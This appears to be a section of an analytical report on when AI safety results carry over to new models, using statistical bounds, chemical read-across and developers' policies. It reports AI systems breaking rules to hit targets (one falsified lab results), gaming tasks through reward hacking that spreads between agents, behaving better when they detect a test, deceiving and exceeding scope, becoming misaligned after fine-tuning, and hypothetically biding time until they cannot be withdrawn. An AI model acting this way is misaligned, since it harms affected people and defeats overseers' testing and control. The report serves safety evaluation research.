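where a and b are the shares of old and new cases that the best classifier gets wrong. If it gets half of each wrong, d is 0. If it makes no mistakes, d is 2, the maximum. The version in the bound needs a more flexible classifier, one that can pick out the cases on which two rules disagree.

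The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any single rule can achieve. Suppose the old cases are alcohols below some toxicity limit, the new cases are reactive substances above it, and all have a log Kow of 2. Because the descriptor values are identical, d is 0. But a rule that uses only log Kow must give both groups the same answer, so it is wrong about every substance in one group, and λ is 1. The bound then permits an error of 100% on the new cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that removing the divergence between two sets of inputs may not be enough.

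Calculating λ requires the correct answers for the new cases, which for AI systems are the safety results the evaluator hoped to avoid collecting. With an error of 5% on old systems and ½d of 0.10, the upper limit on the error for new systems is 17% if λ is 0.02 and 55% if λ is 0.40. The evaluator can't tell from the old results which value applies. The first reasoning models may be an example of a large λ, since a rule that worked for earlier models failed on them.

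The full theorem also adds a margin for estimating the divergence from a sample. For straight-line rules with two descriptors, at 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.5 with 20 old and 20 new systems, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1. With a million cases of each kind, the margin falls to about 0.04, so the bound could be informative for large collections of prompts. For a few dozen models, the bound is mainly useful for showing which assumptions an evaluator is making.

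### Conformal prediction with twenty models

Conformal prediction turns a score for how unusual a case is into a probability without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use it to test whether a new case comes from the same distribution as *n* reference cases:

p = (1 + number of reference cases at least as unusual as the new case)/(n + 1)

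With 20 reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, however strange the new model is. An evaluator using a 1% threshold would need at least 99 reference models.

The number of usable reference cases is often smaller. Models used to build the score can't also serve as reference cases in the formula, so an evaluator who used ten of the twenty models to fit a distance measure would have a minimum of 1/11, or 9.1%. If the twenty models came from five families and the evaluator counted each family once, the minimum would be 1/6, or about 17%.

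The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines as having the same joint probability distribution in any order, as cards from a shuffled deck do. A new case is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, which gives the figure of 1/21. Successive generations of AI models are not exchangeable, because capability tends to rise. The newest frontier model would nearly always rank as the most capable, so a test based on capability would flag it nearly every time.

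Applying the method to prediction errors is more promising. Suppose an evaluator has predicted the compliance rates of 20 hidden models and recorded the errors. A 95% interval for the next model would extend from its predicted rate by the size of the largest error in each direction. This requires only that the errors be exchangeable, which they can be even as capability rises, if the prediction rule works equally well for each generation.

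The assumption can fail even when the model stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. For one deployed configuration, sets calibrated on that configuration included the correct answer 90.2% of the time on average across eight small models. Sets calibrated on other configurations did so only 63.9% of the time on average, and the worst result was 50.8%. The drop was much smaller for other combinations of model and dataset, so an evaluator could not apply a single correction to all of them.

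Statisticians can relax the assumption by giving recent cases more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of reliability is small if the cases most unlike the new one have little weight. But weighting reduces the effective sample size, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. If each of 20 models had 80% of the weight of the next one, they would provide about as much information as nine equally weighted models, and the smallest possible p-value would rise to about 20%.

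### The objection from generalisation

A critic could argue that applicability domains suit the small statistical models used in chemistry but are too restrictive for modern machine learning, because large networks often handle inputs that look very different from their training data. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make image models give the same answer when superficial details change, and that for many uses this is better than flagging the change. A domain based on superficial distance would exclude many cases that the model gets right.

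Some recent evidence supports this objection for strong models. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, asked six models matched medical questions in English and Hausa, a language widely spoken in northern Nigeria. Two raters scored the answers from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful. A frontier model's average fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa, while the average of five small models fell from 1.57 to −0.03. The English results predicted the frontier model's performance in Hausa well but dangerously overstated that of the small models. The study covered only 128 responses and one frontier model, and the researchers had to test in Hausa to learn which models would perform about as well as they did in English.

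The objection is weaker for safety evidence because it concerns how well a network generalises from vast training data, whereas an evaluator may be generalising from results on twenty models. A new model's skill with unfamiliar prompts doesn't make those twenty results more informative about its safety. Safety measures can also generalise less well than capabilities. Feng and colleagues built their guards from large pretrained models, and training the guards on more varied failures helped with some unfamiliar kinds of failure but not reliably with others.

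The objection does justify a wide domain where tests on held-out systems support one. The method that compared pairs of solutions made good predictions that a strict limit on capability would have excluded. Its domain should instead have excluded the first reasoning models until evaluators had tested some of them.

### The measures compared

The measures differ in what they compare, what access they need and what they assume:

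| Measure | Object measured | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical distance, such as leverage or Tanimoto similarity | A substance relative to tested substances | The substance's structure and the reference set's descriptors | Substances with similar descriptors have similar effects |
| Capability distance | A system's ability relative to other systems | Test scores from comparable setups | Safety results change predictably with capability |
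| Behavioural distance from answers | A system's responses relative to other systems' responses | Permission to send prompts | Differences on the chosen prompts reflect differences in the endpoint |
| Similarity of internal activity | Two models' representations of the same texts | Activations from both models | The shared structure includes whatever governs the endpoint |
| OOD score from confidence or energy | An input relative to one model's training data | The model's probabilities or logits | Foreign inputs produce weaker or less certain outputs |
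| OOD score from feature distance | An input relative to one model's training data | Activations and a sample of familiar data | The features contain the relevant difference |
| Comparison of prompts | Test prompts relative to prompts in real use | A sample of user traffic | Similar prompts lead to similar behaviour |
| Domain-adaptation bound | A collection of new cases relative to old ones | Descriptors for both and results for the old cases | One rule works well on both collections |
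| Conformal p-value | A new case's rank among reference cases | Scores for all the cases | The cases are exchangeable |

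## Whether similar systems are similarly safe

An evaluator who uses a distance measure to decide whether old safety results still apply assumes that systems a small distance apart are about equally safe. This assumption is the smoothness premise. In its strict form, already introduced with behavioural maps, two systems' results differ by at most γ times the distance between them. In a weaker form, nearby systems usually have similar results.

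The weaker form is enough for predictions that are accurate on average, but not for severe harms, because one system far more dangerous than its neighbours could do more damage than the evaluator saved by skipping tests on all the others. Testing the premise requires pairs of similar cases with known results, and chemists have many more of these than AI evaluators do.

### Activity cliffs

A small change to a molecule sometimes changes its effect greatly. *Advances in exploring activity cliffs* (Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath, 2020) defines an activity cliff as a pair of structurally similar compounds that act on the same target, such as an enzyme, but differ greatly in potency. Chemists often require at least a hundredfold difference in potency. They count two molecules as similar if their Tanimoto score reaches a set minimum or if they differ at only one site.

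Guha (2012), in *Exploring Uncharted Territories*, describes an index that combines the two quantities:

SALI = |Aᵢ − Aⱼ|/(1 − sim(i, j))

Here A is potency on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten, and sim is the similarity of the two molecules. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a hundredfold difference in potency has an index of 2/0.1 = 20. If the distance is 1 − sim, the index is the change in effect per unit of distance, so γ must be at least as large as the highest index in the data. Two different molecules can have identical fingerprints. If their potencies differ, the index is infinite and no finite value of γ is large enough, as with the alcohol and the reactive substance that share a log Kow.

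A pair of molecules can have a high index without being similar. In one of Guha's data sets, the three highest-ranked pairs had similarities of only 0.2 to 0.3, but their potencies differed by a factor of about 100,000. Anyone using the index to look for cliffs should therefore also set a minimum similarity.

In a large public database, Stumpfe and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of pairs of similar compounds were cliffs, depending on how they measured similarity. But 15% to 40% of the compounds belonged to at least one cliff, because a compound with many near neighbours has many chances to differ sharply from one of them.

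The premise can hold much better than this. *PAD4-DB* (Tarhouni, Bayoudh and colleagues, 2026) examined compounds that block an enzyme involved in cancer and inflammation. Among 12,071 pairs with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.8, only 94 (0.78%) differed at least a hundredfold in potency. Shuffling the potencies at random among all the compounds would have produced about 1,225 such pairs. But shuffling them only among compounds with the same core structure produced about 101, close to the real number. Most of the similarity in potency therefore came from belonging to the same chemical family, and finer similarities within a family did little to prevent large differences in potency.

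The premise can be much less reliable for toxicity. *Innovative Strategies to Develop Chemical Categories* reports on 899 chemicals sorted into clusters. In 29 clusters, the members were 100% structurally similar, but their toxicity matched fully in only 8 of these clusters and by less than 75% in 12.

These exceptions matter for read-across, in which an assessor uses test results from one substance to fill a gap in the data on a similar one. *Supporting Read-Across Using Biological Data* links activity cliffs to major prediction errors and cites this as a reason to define an applicability domain. But a domain based on structure alone won't exclude a cliff, because both molecules are structurally close to tested ones. Adding results from simple biological tests as descriptors may help, much as an AI evaluator can add a new model's answers to a few safety prompts.

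Statistical models tend to miss cliffs because, as Guha explains, they give similar molecules similar predictions. Nearest-neighbour methods, which base each prediction on the most similar known cases, are especially prone to this error. *Optimizing skin sensitization prediction across activity cliffs* (Ukaegbu, Kopańska and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models that predict whether chemicals cause skin allergy. A nearest-neighbour model had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for a random forest, which also did better on similar chemicals with opposite test results. An AI evaluator who assumes that a new system will score the same as the most similar tested one is using a nearest-neighbour method with a single neighbour.

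Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, built test sets in which over 80% of the molecules had a training neighbour with a Tanimoto similarity above 0.5, so a distance check would have accepted many of them. Errors were still at least 15% higher in the regions with the most severe cliffs. But the pairs that defined those cliffs had average similarities of only about 0.04 to 0.11, so the result is weaker evidence about near-identical molecules.

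*Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* introduced a benchmark for separately measuring a model's accuracy on activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different potency. AI evaluators could build a similar benchmark from pairs of systems that are close in capability or design but differ in safety.

### Successive generations of models

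A model and its successor from the same developer are an obvious place to look for such pairs. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* gives agents tasks with a performance target that they may be able to meet only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify. The violation rate is the share of runs in which a panel of language models judged that the agent had intentionally broken a rule:

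| Family | Versions compared | Older model | Newer model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M | 2 and 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
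| Qwen (large) | 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling noise. With about 80 runs per model, the rates for two equally safe models could easily differ by seven or eight percentage points by chance.

The older model's result still helps predict the newer model's. Predicting that each new model will match its predecessor gives an average error of 8.4 points, compared with 12.6 for predicting that every new model will match the average of the older ones. This supports the weaker form of the premise. But only two of the nine predictions were within three points, and the two largest errors were both underestimates of the violation rate.

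Google's open Gemma models show a similar pattern over a longer period. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks on four generations, with three random seeds for each model. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer, as judged by a small language model:

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
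|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 0.0 |

Mitra does not claim statistical significance, because with three seeds per model even the clearest possible difference between two models gives a p-value of 0.10, though every search on Gemma 3 found a higher rate than every search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The judge's labels are also in doubt, since a larger model confirmed 34 of 46 answers that the small judge model had labelled harmful. Agreement was weakest on copyright.

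From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the overall rate fell by about a third, but the rate in the misinformation category roughly tripled. An evaluator who transferred the overall result would have missed the increase in misinformation.

Mitra also replayed the attacks found on each generation against the others. Attacks found on other generations produced harmful answers from Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. That is far below Gemma 2's 19.0%, even though a new search found that Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2. Retesting a new model with old attacks mostly shows whether the developer has fixed old weaknesses.

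A recent OpenAI model shows that version numbers are a poor measure of distance. In September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had described as state of the art in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

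OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), published in December by the security startup Gray Swan, reports that the model cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model listed. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. A model with serious alignment problems and one with an excellent score can therefore be only one minor version apart, though the results don't show how much the two Astra models differ on any one test, because Gray Swan measured cheating and OpenAI had measured deception and unauthorised actions.

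The shelved model also points to a bias in the public record. Developers tend to release the models that pass their tests, so a study of released models will make safety look more stable between versions than it is during development. A company that wants to know how often its old results would have misled it should include the models it decided not to release.

### Small changes to a model

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour widely while leaving most of its abilities intact. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

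The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Comparing only the assistant's code in the two training sets would have shown no difference between them.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported a stronger effect, with misalignment rates of up to 40%, and found it in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Training a single rank-1 adapter, an add-on with a tiny fraction of a model's parameters, was enough to produce the effect. Measured by the number of parameters changed, the distance between the original and misaligned models would have been close to zero.

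Internal features may be better descriptors of a system. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a feature associated with toxic characters helped predict whether a fine-tuned model would become misaligned. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, so a small change can also make a misaligned model safer.

Experimenters caused these cliffs on purpose, and most updates don't include training data of this kind, but misalignment can also arise from training that resembles a developer's normal work. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. After safety training on chat prompts, the model still misbehaved as an agent but behaved well in chat tests, so a map drawn from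 chat answers would probably place it near well-behaved models.

A short direct test would catch the most obvious cases. If a model gives misaligned answers to suitable questions 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight independent answers will be misaligned. The test would fail on another of Betley and colleagues' models, which was misaligned only when the prompt contained a trigger they had chosen. A small behavioural distance is therefore weak evidence that a model fine-tuned by an unknown party is safe.

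### Changes of setting

Safety can also change sharply between similar tasks when the model stays the same. The agent benchmark includes two scenarios in which an assistant analyses experimental data, checks whether the results meet statistical thresholds, and writes a report. The models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. This pair stands out among 40 scenarios, so it is evidence of how large such differences can be rather than how common they are.

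The benchmark has two versions of each scenario, with the same files, tools and rules. One version orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only describes the reward for reaching it. In 80 of 473 complete pairs (17%), a model broke the rules under one wording but not the other. Chance may explain some of these differences, since the researchers ran each version once. In the other 83% of pairs, an evaluator could have correctly inferred the result for one wording from the result for the other.

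Other agents can change an agent's behaviour much more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks.

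In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If half the agents in such a network had a cheating neighbour, about 23% of all agents would cheat. A test of a single agent would not reveal this. Evaluators should therefore treat a group of agents as outside the domain of single-agent results until someone has tested the group.

### Evaluation awareness

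Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness is then a hidden descriptor, because it affects the safety result but the evaluator has not measured it.

Suppose that two models never break a rule when they recognise a test:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios recognised as tests | 10% | 70% |
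| Violation rate in recognised scenarios | 0% | 0% |
| Violation rate in the other scenarios | 10% | 30% |
| Measured violation rate | 9% | 9% |

The old model's measured rate is 0.9 × 10% and the new model's is 0.3 × 30%, so both are 9%. The evaluator would conclude that the old result had transferred perfectly, although the new model is three times as likely to break a rule when it thinks the situation is real. Hiding the newest generation wouldn't expose the problem, because the hidden results would be wrong in the same way.

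Several studies suggest that more capable models are more aware of being evaluated. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same distinction in the activations of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found it was clearer in larger models. Neither result shows that a model would act on the distinction.

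In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

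By 2026, models' awareness of being tested was already limiting what outside evaluators could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, saw no new severe misalignment in preliminary tests. But Apollo did not think the tests provided much evidence either way, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

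If an evaluator knows the share *q* of scenarios that a model recognises and its violation rate *v* in those scenarios, the rate in the others is

u = (measured rate − qv)/(1 − q)

For the new model in the table, this gives 9%/0.3 = 30%. This estimate is much less precise than the original measurement because, with 100 scenarios, it rests on only the 30 that the model did not recognise. Its standard error is about 8 points. The scenarios that a model does not recognise may also differ from the rest in other ways. Finally, *q* is hard to measure, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing.

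More realistic tests avoid some of these difficulties. A test built from real user conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario does. Evaluators should also report how often each model seems to recognise the test. A much higher rate in the new model than in the old one is a reason not to compare their scores directly.

### Whether alignment work carries over to the next model

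Developers reuse alignment techniques as well as safety results, but one can transfer without the other. A training method might work equally well on a new model that still needs all its safety tests repeated.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to transfer a technique. Midtraining is an extra stage between general pretraining and later training for reasoning. An earlier study by Tice and colleagues had found that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI made its own behaviour more aligned, and that documents about misbehaving AI had the opposite effect. OpenAI tried this on a model about the size of its o4-mini:

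1. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses an aligned action, and another on 230,000 in which it chooses a misaligned one. A third copy skipped this stage.
2. They gave all three copies the same training in reasoning, without any safety training.
3. They checked that the copies were about equally capable in science and coding.
4. They tested the copies on multiple-choice questions, in conversation and on agent tasks.

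On questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook. In conversation, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy that had skipped the stage. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

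The multiple-choice results would therefore have been a poor guide to agent tasks, even though both sets of results came from the same three models. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. They covered one model size and one collection of documents, and did not control for evaluation awareness. OpenAI notes that this kind of training might reduce misbehaviour in tests partly by making models more aware of being tested.

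Some people working on alignment think the most important question in the field that experiments can answer is whether techniques transfer from one model to the next. They suggest a test based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test is whether researchers who had spent several years experimenting only with GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024, could have found techniques that would have prevented the attack. If so, there would be some hope of aligning far more capable systems before building them, and if not, that would be very bad news.

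Critics reply that experiments can show that a technique fails to transfer to new models but not that it transfers, because success on the models tried so far doesn't establish that it will work on future ones. A developer may eventually take an irreversible step, such as deploying a system too capable to shut down. The developer may want to do so because the system can do things no earlier system could, but those new abilities also make the earlier evidence less relevant. The critics add that safety requires many things to go right, while a single failure is enough to demonstrate danger. They want safety cases to rest on an understanding of why a system will behave well rather than on its resemblance to earlier ones.

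The critics are right about the asymmetry, and the small number of generations makes it worse. Even if every past generation were a fair guide to the next, an evaluator would need 299 successes in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Developers will not have that many generations to learn from. The experiments are still useful, because they can eliminate techniques that fail early, while mistakes are reversible, and test whether an explanation of a technique's success correctly predicts where it will stop working. An explanation that had passed several such tests would be a better basis for the next step than either a record of successes or an untested theory.

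The disagreement depends partly on whether developers can divide a decisive step into smaller, reversible ones. A developer could give a new model few permissions at first, compare its behaviour with predictions, and add more permissions only while the predictions held. This would keep each new setting close to one already tested. The approach would fail if the model behaved well until it had enough permissions to prevent anyone from withdrawing them, and a model that is good at recognising when it is being tested might do that.

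## Rules for reusing safety evidence from earlier models

Developers update their models too often to repeat every safety test each time, so they and their regulators have written rules for when old results are good enough. Chemical regulators have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Comparing the AI rules with their method, called read-across, makes the AI rules easier to judge.

### Read-across in chemical regulation

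In read-across, an assessor predicts a property of an untested substance (the target) from test results on a similar one (the source). REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, lets companies submit such predictions in place of some animal tests. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) explains how it judges these predictions in its *Read-Across Assessment Framework* (2017), and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published guidance on read-across for food and feed in 2025.

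EFSA's procedure starts with the decision the prediction must support, because this determines how much uncertainty is tolerable. The assessor then describes the target substance and looks for source substances with reliable results on the same endpoint. Several may qualify, and a company might pick the one that looks safest, so ECHA's assessors check whether the choice of source has biased the prediction.

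ECHA also expects the assessor to give a hypothesis for why the two substances should have the same effect, and does not accept a similar structure as sufficient. One common hypothesis is that the body turns the target into the source. For example, enzymes split the solvent butyl acetate into butanol and acetic acid within minutes, so studies of butanol can stand in for studies of how butyl acetate affects internal organs. Butanol studies are a poorer guide to nose irritation, because butyl acetate vapour reaches the nose intact.

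Finally, the assessor states the uncertainty, including the direction of any error. Using butyl acrylate as the source for the less toxic tert-butyl acrylate would overstate the danger to fish, while the reverse would understate it. ECHA's assessors grade each part of the argument from 1 (not acceptable) to 5 (acceptable with high confidence). A company with a weak argument can run short tests, known as bridging studies, on both substances to see whether they behave alike. If they don't, it has to test the target substance.

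### The EU rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The closest equivalent for AI is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A provider normally has to complete a full risk assessment before releasing such a model.

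*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. Every provider must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A new model could therefore rely on old evidence about manipulation but need new tests for cyber offence, just as data on butanol can be used to predict some of butyl acetate's effects but not others.

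A model can serve as a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the provider has everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
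3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
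3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

The benchmarks work like bridging studies, and the search for known differences resembles the justification of similarity. But ECHA expects a reason to believe that two substances will have the same effect, whereas under the Code, providers confirm that they have no reason to expect more risk, which is easier when nobody has looked hard for one.

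Samwald and colleagues partly compensate for this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but they don't say how wide. Suppose the reference model and the new model each answer about half of a 300-question benchmark correctly. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the new model is less than 2 points better, the provider would need it to score about 5 points lower than the reference. With 3,000 questions, roughly equal scores would be enough. If the provider could instead treat any difference within the margin of error as negligible, a shorter, less precise test would make the condition easier to meet.

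A provider whose model qualifies can skip several duties:

- having independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk
- giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards
- updating its report to the AI Office every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk identified
- publishing a summary of the report

The provider must still tell the AI Office how the two models meet the conditions. But most of the duties it can skip by claiming similarity involve people outside the company, so a wrong claim also removes some of the best chances for others to discover the mistake.

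Other duties in the Code, which also apply to exempt models, reduce this risk. Every report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, which is close to stating an applicability domain. The provider must update the report if one of those conditions arises or if anything else materially undermines the argument, such as new tools, further training or a serious incident involving a similar model. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

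If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. Six months is reasonable for a gap in the paperwork, but harder to defend if the reference model turns out to be dangerous, because the newer model qualified by being similar to it. The provider still has a general duty to keep risks acceptable during those months, but the rule doesn't require it to withdraw the newer model.

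### Anthropic's change from a number to a judgement

Anthropic's earlier policies came closer to a measured cut-off. Under its May 2025 policy, the company compared each new model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. It ran a new assessment if effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The executive responsible for the policy could also order one. A model below these limits needed no further testing for dangerous capabilities.

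If an assessment put a model just below a dangerous capability threshold, the same executive could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

The six-month interval was originally three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its evaluations three days late, using the extra time to improve them, and that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. The first policy also specified a sixfold buffer, a margin of further scaling between the tested model and a dangerous capability. Anthropic removed the figure because its methods could not confidently predict this margin, which meant in effect that it could not measure how far its evidence extended.

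Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating AI research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either type of analysis.

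A judgement can take account of improvements that effective compute misses, such as better tools, but it is also harder to dispute. In the same month as the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Earlier, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities, which at least set a fixed model for comparison.

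The current policy also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. Chemists do the same when they read across from a category of substances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four arguments that its current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of these draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would undermine the argument from earlier models more than an argument from direct tests.

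### The Google and OpenAI rules

Google conducts a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and only if the improvement could undermine the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. To check for improvement, Google considers the version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

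Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model could reach a critical level between assessments. These thresholds serve the same purpose as the buffer Anthropic abandoned. Much depends on whether Google calls a release a new model or a later version of an old one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, involves more routine testing, with automated evaluations of every covered model before release. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, so missing evidence can lead to stronger safeguards. The framework's rule for reusing an older report is looser. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and one accepted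 reason for leaving it unchanged is that the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

Another accepted reason is that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's matching exemption applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. A provider following OpenAI's wording could therefore leave a report unchanged even if the model's tendency to deceive had changed. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the company's internal procedure may be closer to the Code. The summary also provides for updates whenever something materially undermines the basis for accepting a model's risks.

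OpenAI's separate voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), may change soon. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising it after a model called Astra came close to a critical level of cyber capability. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence about Astra as preliminary.

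| Rule | Point of comparison | What prompts new work | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code exemption | A reference model the provider chooses | Higher scores, a new risk scenario or a known difference that raises risk | Six months, unless exempt |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The last fully assessed model | Fourfold effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements |
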